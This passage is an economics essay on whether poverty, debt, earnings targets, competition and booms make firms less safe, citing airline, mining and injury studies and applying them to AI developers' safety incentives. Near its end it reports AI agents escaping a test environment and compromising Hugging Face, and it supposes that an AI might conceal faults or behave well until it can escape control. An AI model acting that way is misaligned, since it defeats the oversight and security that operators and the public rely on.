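In some versions of the model, poverty does not reduce care. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, showed that if people dislike risk, some who could not pay for the harm they might cause will spend more on care than some who could. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses conditions under which poor firms take more care than is efficient, and argues that they never do so if precautions reduce only the size of the harm. One source of excessive care is that an accident would bankrupt the firm anyway, so the firm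 would also lose any money it had saved by skipping precautions. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening, this lowers the effective price of precautions by only 1%, so it should matter little for rare disasters.

### When the firm may not survive to use its reputation

Building a reputation for quality costs money now and brings in customers later. Suppose an airline can spend 1 million on its service this year and earn an extra 1.5 million next year if it is still in business. If it has a 95% chance of surviving, the expected return is 1.43 million and the spending is worthwhile. At 60%, the expected return falls to 0.9 million, and the owners are better off keeping the money.

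Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can make a firm's promise of high quality less believable. They also found that debt may make the promise more believable if the firm's assets would fetch a high price in liquidation. This is plausibly because creditors would take the proceeds, so the owners would gain little by running down the firm's reputation and closing it.

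Supermarkets are a simple example, because customers notice an empty shelf. *Running on Empty?* (Matsa, 2011) found that shops with heavy debts ran out of goods more often. Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5* puts the increase at 8 to 9% and describes Safeway, an American chain that borrowed heavily in 1986. Within two years it had cut its inventory by $75 million. This saved $19 million a year, but Matsa estimates that it reduced long-run profits by about $68 million.

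Airlines' service worsened in financial distress but was better in bankruptcy than in distress, according to Phillips and Sertsios's *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2011), which measures quality by mishandled baggage and punctuality. American bankruptcy law may explain the recovery, since it holds off creditors while a company reorganises, which gives the airline both cash and a reason to invest in its future.

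Unlike a lost suitcase, a skipped inspection goes unnoticed by passengers and damages an airline's reputation only if it leads to a crash. An airline that doubts it will last two more years therefore has little commercial reason to pay for the inspection. Rose notes that insurers and employees also watch for neglect and that regulators set minimum standards, so even a failing airline can't cut safety as freely as it can cut baggage staff.

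### Why safety goes before other spending

Expensive credit reduces the present value of distant benefits most. When the interest rate rises from 8% to 25%, a benefit due in one year loses 14% of its present value, while a benefit due in five years loses 52%. The benefits of safety spending often take years to arrive, and Cohn and Wardlaw add that because serious accidents are rare, managers find it hard to show investors what the money achieved. A cut in advertising may reduce sales within months, but a year without accidents after a cut in maintenance can look like evidence that the spending was unnecessary.

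Profitable firms have the same temptation when investors are watching a short-term target. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at American firms that just met stock analysts' profit forecasts with rates at firms that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. Injuries were more common at the firms that just met them, which had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending. The difference was 5 to 15%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The pressure on managers can be severe. eBay's shares fell 22% when its quarterly profit was one cent per share below the forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

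This finding fits poorly with the simplest version of the argument, that safety depends only on money. If it did, the firms that missed their forecasts should have had the most injuries. Managers instead seem to have cut corners when doing so could still help them meet a target, which is closer to what organisational theorists would expect.

### Slack, threats and targets

Those theorists use the term slack, which Vanacker, Zahra and Collewaert define as resources beyond the minimum needed to sustain routine operations. The idea is central to Richard Cyert and James March's 1963 behavioural theory of the firm. Slack includes people's time as well as money. A maintenance crew with a free afternoon can investigate an odd noise in a pump, whereas a fully booked crew must leave it or stop other work. Vanacker and colleagues found that surplus staff can hurt a firm's performance, which gives managers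 a reason to remove them, but a plant may need engineers in an emergency who seem idle in a normal week.

A threat can also harm safety before any money runs out. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981) sets out the threat-rigidity thesis, which holds that people and organisations respond to danger by taking in less information, concentrating control in fewer hands, and falling back on what they know best. A threat here means an outside event that seems likely to harm their vital interests. Amabile and Conti (1999) applied this definition to a company cutting its workforce. In a refinery under such a threat, a technician's warning might never reach the executives who now make every decision.

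Whether rigidity makes a firm less safe depends on its habits. It may lead a crew to stick to a strict safety checklist, or a plant to keep pursuing its usual production quotas. The evidence for the thesis is also thinner than its popularity suggests. Staw and colleagues based the thesis on earlier research and collected no new data. More than four decades later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Old Habits Die Hard* that researchers had often applied the theory loosely and still needed to clarify which threats cause rigidity.

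James March and Zur Shapira later reported in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) that managers pay little attention to probability estimates and a great deal to critical performance targets. Such a manager may not care much whether the chance of an explosion is 1% or 0.5%, but will care whether the division meets its targets.

March and Shapira proposed that managers switch their attention between two reference points, the performance they aim for and the point at which the organisation fails. Managers who are below target and focused on it take more risks to reach it. Managers focused on survival become more cautious as failure approaches. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, had already found a similar split among 224 managers. When no loss could ruin the firm, 71% preferred to gamble on returns below target.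 When 75 of them faced possible ruinous losses, 64% switched to avoiding risk.

A firm's wealth may determine which reference point its managers focus on. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, tested this idea on 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, treating factory expansion as a risky decision. When performance fell further below target, small firms took fewer risks. Large firms, which could survive more bad years, either took more risks or did not change.

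Managers close to failure will not necessarily protect safety. The risk in the shipbuilding study was financial, and a manager can reduce financial risk in ways that create physical danger. Postponing a repair is certain to save cash and adds a small chance of an accident, so a manager worried about next month's wages may see it as the cautious choice. But a manager who thinks an accident is the greater threat to the firm's survival will make the repair.

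### The rich racer and the poor monopolist

The race view and the view that safety depends on spare money lead to the same predictions for most firms, but to different predictions for a rich firm facing fierce competition and a poor firm with no rivals.

| | Safety if racing is the main cause | Safety if money is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rich firm, fierce contest | low | high |
| Poor firm, fierce contest | low | low |
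| Rich monopolist | high | high |
| Poor monopolist | high | low |

Evidence that struggling firms in competitive markets have more accidents fits both the view that competition reduces safety and the view that a lack of money does. A price war, for example, brings both competition and financial strain, so researchers need to vary one while holding the other steady. Matsa's work on supermarkets shows that the two can have opposite effects. Debt increased shortages, but in *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (2011) Matsa found that competition from Wal-Mart, the discount chain, reduced them by about a third. Shoppers can see a shortage, however, so this result doesn't show how competition affects hidden dangers.

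The prediction for a rich firm in a race is also weaker than the table implies. A firm with ample cash can finance safety and expects to benefit from its reputation, but it may still be unable to pay for the harm it could cause. If a company worth 1 trillion could do 50 trillion of damage, its owners stand to lose only 2% of that amount, compared with 5% in the example of the firm with 50 million in assets. March and Shapira's account also suggests that if the company aims to be first, falling behind may make its managers take more risks, however much money the company has.

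Observing how firms spend extra cash would help to distinguish the two views. Extra cash should raise safety investment at a poor firm, whether or not it has rivals. Lack of money does not limit safety investment at a rich firm, which may spend the extra cash on speed if it is in a race.

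## The view that competition and danger make firms safer

A third view is that competition should improve safety. Customers can leave a careless firm only if a rival can serve them, so an accident should lose a firm more customers in a crowded market than in a monopoly. Danger should also improve safety, because managers who have seen an explosion know how much they would lose in another.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, takes this view of AI. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes him as saying that safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions" and needs no extraordinary steps such as a pause. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of an essay Narayanan wrote with Sayash Kapoor, adds that markets can favour safety in aviation and self-driving cars because people can tell who caused a harm and the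 law settles who pays for it. Social media companies have had weaker incentives because their harms are harder to trace.

### What a crash costs an airline

Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a plane crash, but an airline can't insure itself against passengers who stay away. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, measured this loss by comparing demand after crashes with the demand otherwise expected. They found little or no loss before 1978, when the American government still controlled fares and routes, and weak signs of a loss afterwards. This view predicts such a change, since deregulation gave passengers more airlines to choose from, but the evidence is thin.

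In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage put the temporary loss of demand after a crash at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. They also report Borenstein and Zimmerman's estimate that a crash reduced the value of the airline's shares by only $4.5 million on average. The two figures need not conflict, because revenue isn't profit and the estimate of lost demand is uncertain.

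Aircraft makers seem to lose more than airlines do after a crash. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that a manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million in market value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the structure of its aircraft. Lawsuits and regulation did not account for the whole loss, so Chalk concluded that the market itself penalizes unsafe designs. The loss may be larger for manufacturers because they sell to airlines, whose engineers can judge an aircraft better than passengers can.

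The airlines' losses are still "quite small relative to the total social cost of the accident", as Borenstein and Zimmerman put it. If a crash kills 100 people and we value each life at only $1 million, a loss of $4.5 million is less than 5% of the harm. The airline's insurer pays much of the compensation, so the airline's incentive to prevent the crash depends heavily on whether insurers notice careless airlines and charge them more.

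Investors seem to distinguish between airlines that are at fault and airlines that are unlucky. The policy magazine Regulation (1987) described a study in which airlines' shares fell by an average of 2.4%, or $7.3 million, after crashes caused by pilot error, but did not react to other crashes. A market that reacts this way rewards care, but the penalty depends on someone finding the cause. Crash investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders, whereas a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice may leave no sign that it harmed anyone.

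In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large movements in airline share prices after accidents. They attributed these to short-term trading by investors and concluded that share-price losses give airlines no direct motive to become safer.

Competition can also weaken the penalty for an accident, because it lowers the profit on each customer who leaves. Suppose an airline with no rivals earns $50 per passenger and loses 20,000 passengers after a crash, which costs it $1 million. An airline with many rivals might lose 100,000 passengers but earn only $5 from each, so the crash costs it $0.5 million. Competition therefore makes accidents more expensive only if the number of customers who leave grows faster than the profit on each one shrinks.

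AI companies may face a weaker penalty than airlines. Legal scholar Kolt (2024) argues that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms they cause. Even if a court traced a catastrophe to the company responsible, it could not take more than the company owns, which is the problem Shavell identified.

### Safety as a selling point

A firm can profit from safety before any accident if its product goes wrong less often than its rivals' products. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this for firms that build on a language model supplied by another company. Imagine several travel agencies that use the same model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may lose customers or pay a fine. Both the agencies and the provider can reduce such errors by paying for safety training.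 The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much training to add with its own data, which improves only its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*N*^β. Here *N* is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot, *b* is the part of the cost that more data can reduce, β measures how quickly data reduces it, and *a* is the rest of the cost. An agency adds data until one more example costs as much as it saves. This happens at *N* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of an example and *A* is how strongly the agency's profit responds to its cost per sale.

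Competition affects safety through *A*. An agency with lower costs can expand, partly by taking customers from other agencies. The agency gains from those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. Suppose there are five agencies whose services have a similarity of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Tsoy's formulas then imply that rivals lose 57 cents for every dollar an agency gains by lowering its costs. If β is 1, the agencies choose 53% more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

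However, an industry's profit is a low standard for safety. With the same numbers, the agencies choose about 3% less safety than would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, which adds the benefit customers get from the product to the industry's profit but omits the harm accidents do to them. If the services are closer substitutes, with a value of 0.8, the agencies exceed this standard too.

More competitors can also reduce safety. With the original numbers, going from two agencies to ten lowers each agency's target safety level by a third. Each agency sells less, so it saves less by preventing errors, as Vives found for investments in cutting costs. The provider may make up the difference, because its training improves every agency's chatbot and becomes more worthwhile as the number of agencies grows.

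The provider may still invest too little, because it pays the full cost of its training and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the training would cost 6 million and save the agencies a total of 10 million. If the provider has half the bargaining power, it can raise its fees by only 5 million, so it does not do the training. The agencies could pay more and still profit, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for the others' savings. The provider invests more if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges for each piece of text, because charging per piece discourages use and leaves less profit to share.

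The competitors in this model are the travel agencies, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are in the provider's position. Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers and argues that competition among them would lower their fees without changing their investment in safety. The model therefore gives no reason to expect that a race between AI developers would make their models safer. It also can't show that a race would make them less safe, because in Tsoy's model safety training never delays a release or makes the product less useful.

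The main objection to safety as a selling point is that it motivates sellers to prevent only the failures that cost them money. The agencies in Tsoy's analysis care about bad advice because customers complain or regulators issue fines. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks, and the firms in it have no reason to pay for residual safety.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has argued that one company's standards can improve its rivals' standards without any customer asking for it. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, no company had published such a policy before. Anthropic later said it had hoped to encourage other AI companies to introduce similar policies, which it called "a race to the top". If its rivals have such a policy, a company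 without one may look careless to regulators, journalists and the engineers it wants to hire.

Blockchain News reports that, according to Anthropic's own review, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The timing is consistent with imitation but doesn't prove it, because all three companies faced the same public concern about AI that year. Publishing a framework is also easier than delaying a model for six months. A rival can copy the document without delaying its models, and outsiders may struggle to tell the difference.

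Imitation can also lower standards. Anthropic revised its policy so that its promise to delay dangerous models depended on its lead over competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objected that the company would no longer hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. GovAI hoped other companies would copy the new policy's public risk reports but feared they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A race to the top therefore needs a leader that maintains its standards when they become difficult to keep.

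### Waiting for a rival to go first

Most race models assume that a firm loses by being late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds that being late also has an advantage, because a firm can learn from what happens to its rival.

In this model, two firms each decide whether to release an AI product now or to test it privately and decide later. A safe product earns profits in both periods. An unsafe one causes a disaster, and the firm pays part of the damages and then withdraws the product. Testing never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it misses some unsafe ones. The products may share flaws because AI companies use similar methods. If only one firm releases now and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other firm enters.

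A numerical example shows how competition can delay a release. Suppose the products share every flaw and have a 14% chance of being unsafe. Serving the whole market with a safe product earns 1 per period, and a disaster costs 10 in damages. Tests catch 75% of unsafe products, and a firm that releases first keeps 60% of the market. The model then gives each firm these expected profits:

| | If the rival releases now | If the rival tests first |
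|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Test first | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Each firm does better by testing first, whatever its rival does. If the rival releases now, the firm that waits learns for free whether its own product is safe. If the rival waits, a firm that releases alone bears the whole risk of paying damages. Both firms therefore test first, although each would earn more if both released now. Competition makes them more careful than they would be if they coordinated their releases, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry" because they compare it with the outcome that maximises the firms' joint profit. For the public, testing first reduces the chance of disaster from 14% to about 6%.

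The result changes if we vary the advantage of going first and the quality of the tests:

| Share kept by the first mover | Unsafe products caught by tests | Choice that maximises joint profit | What the firms do | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | Release now | Both test first | 6% |
| 60% | 90% | Test first | Both test first | 3% |
| 90% | 75% | Release now | Both release now | 14% |
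| 90% | 90% | Test first | Either both test or both release | 3% or 14% |

When the first mover keeps 90% of the market and tests are good, each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Both may release early because they fear missing out, even though both would earn more by testing.

Waiting to learn from a rival is most attractive when the products share flaws, the firms' own tests are weak, the danger is high, and going first brings only a small advantage. When tests are good, however, shared flaws can make waiting less attractive. A firm with a reliable test has little to learn from its rival's experience, and if both products are likely to be safe, the firms will probably have to share the market later, so each has more to gain by establishing itself first.

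Greater danger makes firms more cautious in this model, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the damages equal one period's profit. As the probability that the product is unsafe rises above 50%, the typical problem changes from releasing too early to waiting too long. Above about 73%, neither firm releases early, whether or not they coordinate.

The condition least likely to hold for AI is that going first brings only a small advantage. Choi and colleagues expect a large advantage, partly because users' corrections help a company improve its model and customers find it hard to switch once an AI system has learned their habits.

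Firms also wait only if a disaster would cost them enough. In the model's monopoly case, a firm releases at the best time for society if it pays for the same fraction of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the firm receives a third of the benefit, so it should pay for a third of the harm. But no company could pay a third of the cost of a large enough catastrophe.

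The model's most important assumption may be that a disaster is visible and ends when the firm withdraws its product. Some harms take years to appear, and a firm watching its rival during those years would wrongly conclude that its own product was safe. Others are irreversible. For example, a developer can't recall an AI model once people have downloaded it. And a firm that waits learns nothing useful from a rival's catastrophe if both firms are destroyed by it.

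### Fear and complacency

Managers learn about danger from experience as well as from rivals. Suppose the managers of a chemical plant think the chance of a serious accident is equally likely to be 1% or 10% a year, which makes their average estimate 5.5%. After 20 years without an accident, their estimate should fall to about 2.2%. If an accident then happens, it should rise to about 6.4%. The plant's actual risk hasn't changed, but a safety measure that halves it is now worth about three times as much to them as it was just before the accident.

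This way of learning works well while the plant's precautions stay the same. Complacency begins when managers cut precautions because nothing has gone wrong, forgetting that the precautions may be the reason. The plant then becomes more dangerous as its managers become more confident. If complacency is the main influence on safety, firms will be most careless after long quiet periods, including prosperous ones, and most careful after a scare. If safety instead depends on spare money, a prosperous firm will be safer.

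For AI companies, this argument implies that safety investment partly corrects itself. A company pays for safety as long as it is good for business. If it invests too little as its models become more powerful, the models misbehave in public, which worries customers and governments and makes safety more commercially valuable. LawAI reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. On this account, a visible failure like that gives every developer a stronger reason to invest in security.

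The argument implies that charities funding AI safety research mostly save companies money when they pay for work the companies would soon have done for commercial reasons. If the work prevents small incidents that would have alarmed companies and governments, it may also reduce the pressure for larger improvements. Neither problem applies to research that companies have no commercial reason to do, such as developing ways to verify an international treaty on AI.

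Fear of another incident can also lead a company to hide problems instead of solving them. The quickest way to prevent embarrassing failures may be to train a model until it stops misbehaving in ways people notice, but this could leave the underlying fault in place or teach the model to conceal it. Managers would then see fewer incidents and become more confident even though the danger remained.

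Even a company that learns honestly from accidents needs small failures to come before large ones. Chemical plants have leaks and near misses that warn of explosions. An AI system capable of escaping human control might give no such warning, because it could have reason to behave well until it could escape. If the resulting disaster killed everyone, the company could not lose customers or be fined afterward. Only fear of the disaster beforehand could restrain it, and that fear would be weaker than the danger warrants because of the hazard externality.

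## Whether safety is worse in lean years or in booms

In a good year, a firm has more money for new equipment. But an hour of safety training also costs more, because workers could have spent it producing goods that now sell for more. Accidents should become rarer when business is good if the extra money matters more, and more common if the lost output does. Economists have found both patterns, largely because they made different comparisons.

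### Poor airlines and indebted factories

Rose studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. The model calculates each airline's expected accidents by multiplying its number of flights by an accident rate that can vary with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). Rose used the previous year's margin because accidents cost airlines money, so in a same-year comparison, low profits caused by a crash could look like the cause of it.

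Airlines whose margins were 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation in this sample) had 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the average accident rate for 1981 to 1986, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

On its own, this result doesn't show that profits make airlines safer, because competent managers may both make more money and prevent more accidents. Suppose one airline averages a margin of 8% and 2 accidents per million departures, while another averages 2% and 4 accidents. Their managers could account for the whole difference. Rose therefore compared each airline with its own average. If the first airline has more than 2 accidents per million departures after less profitable years, and the second has fewer than 4 after more profitable ones, a lasting difference in competence can't be the reason. In this comparison, the link between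 profit and safety was stronger and more precisely estimated, which supports the idea that low profits cause accidents. But a new chief executive who improved both profits and maintenance could still produce the same pattern.

The link was strongest at small airlines. When Rose compared each airline with itself over time, the same rise in margin went with about 21% fewer accidents at small airlines and 14% fewer at medium-sized ones. The estimate for large airlines was 5%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and it was almost exactly zero in the basic comparison between airlines.

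Accidents are so rare that these differences between size groups could be due to chance. Rose therefore examined incidents as well, which are hazardous events that cause no serious harm. Airlines reported them almost 30 times as often as accidents. A margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones, but slightly more at large ones. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, airlines have some discretion over what they report, so the increase at large airlines may only reflect more careful reporting in prosperous years.

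Rose suggested that large airlines may have easier access to credit or that regulators may watch them more closely. Either would make a bad year less likely to reduce their safety spending. Rose excluded commuter airlines for lack of data, so even the "small" airlines in this study were large by the industry's standards.

*Flying safe*, by Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, reviews studies with mixed results on this link, including a 1986 study by Devra Golbe that found no significant relationship between profits and accidents. Small samples may explain some of the disagreement. When Rose split the data into ten-year periods, the uncertainty of the estimate doubled. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, by Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), used more years of data from after the 1978 deregulation and again found that less profitable airlines had more accidents.

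Cohn and Wardlaw tested whether a shortage of money also makes factories and other workplaces more dangerous. They linked American injury records from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of the firms that owned the workplaces, and compared each of about 7,900 workplaces with itself over time. When a firm's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate was 5.6% higher the next year. At a plant with 1,000 workers, that would mean about two more injuries a year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%.

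The timing suggests that debt came before the injuries. A firm's debt predicted its injury rate for at least two years afterwards, but its injury rate was unrelated to its later debt. However, the cash a firm held or earned did not predict injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. If spare money keeps workers safe, cash should have predicted injuries too.

A firm may be short of cash because it has just spent heavily on safety, so ordinary changes in cash are hard to interpret. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they compared workplaces of affected firms with similar workplaces of unaffected firms.

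| Event | Affected firms | Change in their cash | Effect on injuries of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday of 2004, which cut the tax on profits brought home from abroad from 35% to 5.25% | Firms with foreign profits | Increase | 8.7% fewer |
| Credit crisis of 2007–08, when firms struggled to replace loans that fell due | Firms with large debts due in 2008 | Decrease | 11.9% more |
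| Swings in the oil price, 2002–09 | Oil companies, at their workplaces outside the oil business | Increase when oil prices rose | 8.4% fewer |

The last column overstates what happened in practice, because one standard deviation of cash flow equals 14.6% of a firm's assets. For the average affected workplace, the tax holiday gave the owner cash equal to only about 4% of its assets, and injuries fell by about 2.4%.

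The tests also differ in quality. Injury rates at affected and unaffected workplaces moved almost in parallel before the tax holiday, so the later gap is fairly convincing evidence of an effect. The credit crisis test is weaker because the trends already differed before the crisis, and the oil test covers only 19 affected firms. Still, to explain all three results, a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in three groups of firms that barely overlap. In the tax and oil tests, the effect was also stronger at firms with more debt, as one would expect if a shortage of money were the cause.

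Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate that each additional injury costs a firm about $99,000 through higher wages, lost production and other expenses. If that is right, some indebted firms were probably skipping precautions that would have saved more than they cost. The estimate is rough, since bad management could both cause injuries and lower a firm's value.

Fuel prices provide another test, because higher prices leave an airline with less money without making its flights more valuable. Fuel makes up 20 to 30% of airlines' operating costs, according to *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance* (Stamolampros, 2022). Using monthly records for American airlines, Stamolampros found more accidents and incidents when fuel prices, interest rates or stock-market volatility rose. These pressures seemed to affect safety through managers' decisions, measured by violations of health and safety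 rules, rather than through employees' mood, measured by their online reviews. Fuel prices may also affect safety more directly, since an airline that loads less reserve fuel to save money leaves its pilots fewer alternatives in bad weather.

### Why injuries rise in booms

National statistics usually show that work is safer in recessions than in booms, so money can't be the only influence on safety. *The business cycle and the incidence of workplace injuries* (Asfaw, Pana-Cryan and Rosa, 2011) compared American injury rates from 1976 to 2007 with the state of the economy in five sectors. LHSFNA, a health and safety fund for construction labourers, used this research to warn in *Economic Recovery May Spur On-the-Job Injuries* that construction injuries would probably increase as the economy recovered. One explanation, from *Business-cycle Influences on Work-related Disability in Construction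 and Manufacturing* (1989), is that growing production requires people to work faster, and they neglect precautions.

Some of the increase may reflect more reporting rather than more injuries. Boone and van Ours (2006) argue in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?* that workers hide injuries in a recession because they fear for their jobs. Using data from 16 rich countries, they concluded that accident rates follow the business cycle because of changes in reporting, not changes in safety. In *Recessions are bad for workplace safety*, Boone, van Ours and colleagues found that Austrian workers who reported an accident were indeed more likely to lose their jobs later.

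Deaths are a better test than injuries, because a worker can't conceal a fatal accident. *Higher unemployment and higher work-related traumatic fatality* found that deaths at work in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan became more common as unemployment rose between 2007 and 2018, although the risk dropped again at the highest unemployment rates. Injuries usually follow the opposite pattern. The study covers only 12 years in one province, so it is weak evidence that recessions cause more deaths at work, but it is a reason not to conclude from injury statistics alone that booms do.

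National figures also can't separate firms that are short of money from firms that have plenty. The studies of individual firms can, but they exclude most of the effect of a boom. Rose's model gives each calendar year its own average accident rate, and Cohn and Wardlaw's gives one to each industry in each year, which removes anything that affects every airline or every steelworks at once. The studies therefore compare firms by whether they are richer or poorer than usual relative to their competitors. Both kinds of study could be right, since extra money could make a firm safer while a boom makes its whole industry more dangerous.

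### What a higher price does to a mine

Metal mines allow researchers to separate these effects. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, begin with a model in which three things determine the number of accidents *A*:

- Output, *q*. Accidents increase with output, and each additional tonne is more dangerous than the last because miners must dig deeper or work in less stable ground.
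- Training, *T*. It prevents accidents but takes workers away from production, so a mine that produces more trains less.
- Safety equipment, *E*. It prevents accidents and costs money. A mine whose metal sells for more can finance it more cheaply.

Let *p* be the price of the metal. The effect of a price rise on accidents is then the sum of three terms:

d*A*/d*p* = (∂*A*/∂*q*)(d*q*/d*p*) + (∂*A*/∂*T*)(d*T*/d*q*)(d*q*/d*p*) + (∂*A*/∂*E*)(d*E*/d*p*)

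A higher price affects a mine's accidents in three ways. The mine produces more, which causes more accidents. The extra production also leaves less time for training, which raises accidents further. But the mine can afford better equipment, which prevents some accidents. For example, a 10% price rise at a mine with 100 accidents a year might add 2 accidents through higher output and 1 through lost training, and prevent 1.5 through better equipment, for a net increase of 1.5. If the equipment prevented 4 instead, accidents would fall by 1. The theory doesn't determine whether the equipment effect outweighs the other two.

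A payment unrelated to the price of the mine's own metal affects only the third term. It does not make an extra tonne more valuable, so the mine has no reason to speed up or cut training, and accidents should fall.

Charles and colleagues tested both predictions with quarterly records from American mines between 1983 and 2015. They chose 16 metals that trade on world markets, where one American mine is too small to influence the price. When the Soviet Union broke up, for instance, Russia sold large amounts of aluminium abroad and the world price fell, for reasons unrelated to safety at American mines. The researchers compared each mine with itself a year earlier to remove seasonal effects and lasting differences between mines.

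A 1% price rise led a mine to employ 0.23% more people and work 0.33% more hours in the next quarter. Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15%. If the relationship holds for larger changes, doubling the price would raise that rate by about 11%. Government inspectors making routine visits also found 0.13% more safety violations for each 1% rise in the price, including more that they blamed on serious negligence by the operator.

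The violations that inspectors find are a more direct measure of safety effort than injuries, which could increase without any change in the company's precautions, for example if miners became tired. A mine that has more violations when its metal is expensive is probably doing less to comply, even though it has more money.

Changes in reporting don't seem to explain the result, because severe injuries, which are hard to hide, also rose with the price. New workers explain only part of it. The increase was about three times as large among miners who had been at the mine for less than six months, but injuries also rose among more experienced miners. Future prices, which can't affect a mine's decisions today, had no effect on injuries.

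Testing the second prediction requires a source of money that doesn't change the value of a mine's own output. Many mines belong to companies that also mine other metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the silver price gives it cash to spend at the gold mine without raising the value of an ounce of gold. Cohn and Wardlaw use the same idea in their test of oil companies' other businesses.

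A 1% rise in the average metal price at a mine's sister mines lowered the mine's injury rate by 0.021%, holding the price of its own metal constant. The result was nearly the same when Charles and colleagues counted only sister mines in other counties, which makes it unlikely that the company was moving workers between sites. Prices of randomly chosen metals that the company didn't produce had no effect.

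Comparing the fall of 0.021% with the rise of 0.15% doesn't show how much money matters relative to lost output. When the price of silver rises, the gold mine may receive only a small part of the extra cash, and the 0.15% already includes any benefit a mine gets from its own higher income.

A better comparison is between mines that belong to larger companies and standalone mines. A mine in a larger company can draw on cash from elsewhere in the company, so a higher price for its own metal should do less to relieve a shortage of money. The injury rate at these mines rose by 0.164% for each 1% rise in the price, compared with 0.074% at standalone mines. If the two kinds of mine differed only in their access to money, the extra cash from higher prices would have prevented over half of the increase in injuries that standalone mines would otherwise have had. This estimate is rough, because the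 mines surely differ in other ways and the difference between the two rates is only borderline statistically significant.

The mining results are the best available evidence on whether safety is worse in lean years or in booms, because they show both effects in one industry with one measure of safety. They are also relevant to rich firms in fierce competition, for which the race view and the spare-money view make opposite predictions. When output became more valuable, injuries rose most at the mines with the best access to money. However, mines are not in a race. A gold mine that produces more doesn't stop another from selling its gold, so a higher price rewards speed without any threat from a rival.

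The danger also depends on how easily a firm can expand. An underground mine can dig new tunnels into rock that was previously too expensive to work, while an open-pit mine has fixed boundaries. Charles and colleagues found that employment responded about twice as strongly to prices at underground mines as at open-pit mines, and that injuries also seemed to rise more at underground mines.

### Close to the target

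Managers can also feel pressed for time when demand hasn't changed, because they are about to meet or miss a target. Madsen (2013), in *Perils and profits*, compared accidents at American airlines with how far each airline was from its profit goal. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, the study covered 133 airlines and 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its goal. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that the airline's performance was above or below the goal. The same pattern appeared in 5,829 less serious incidents.

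A hump-shaped relationship could explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies. A researcher who fits a straight line to it will find that profits improve safety when most of the airlines in the sample are above their goals, and that profits harm safety when most are below. Even so, Rose's estimates imply that airlines in serious trouble should be the most dangerous, while Madsen found them safer than airlines just short of their goal. Khadivar and colleagues report that Fardnia and others examined accidents from 1990 to 2009, nearly the same years as Madsen, and again found that more profitable airlines had fewer accidents, so the question remains open.

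Madsen doubts that managers deliberately trade safety for profit. People take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it. For example, a supervisor might approve a quick repair to keep a flight on time in a month when punctuality seems especially important. An airline far ahead of its goal doesn't need to take the risk, and one far behind wouldn't reach its goal even by taking it. This fits March and Shapira's theory that managers take risks when they focus on a target and become cautious when they focus on survival.

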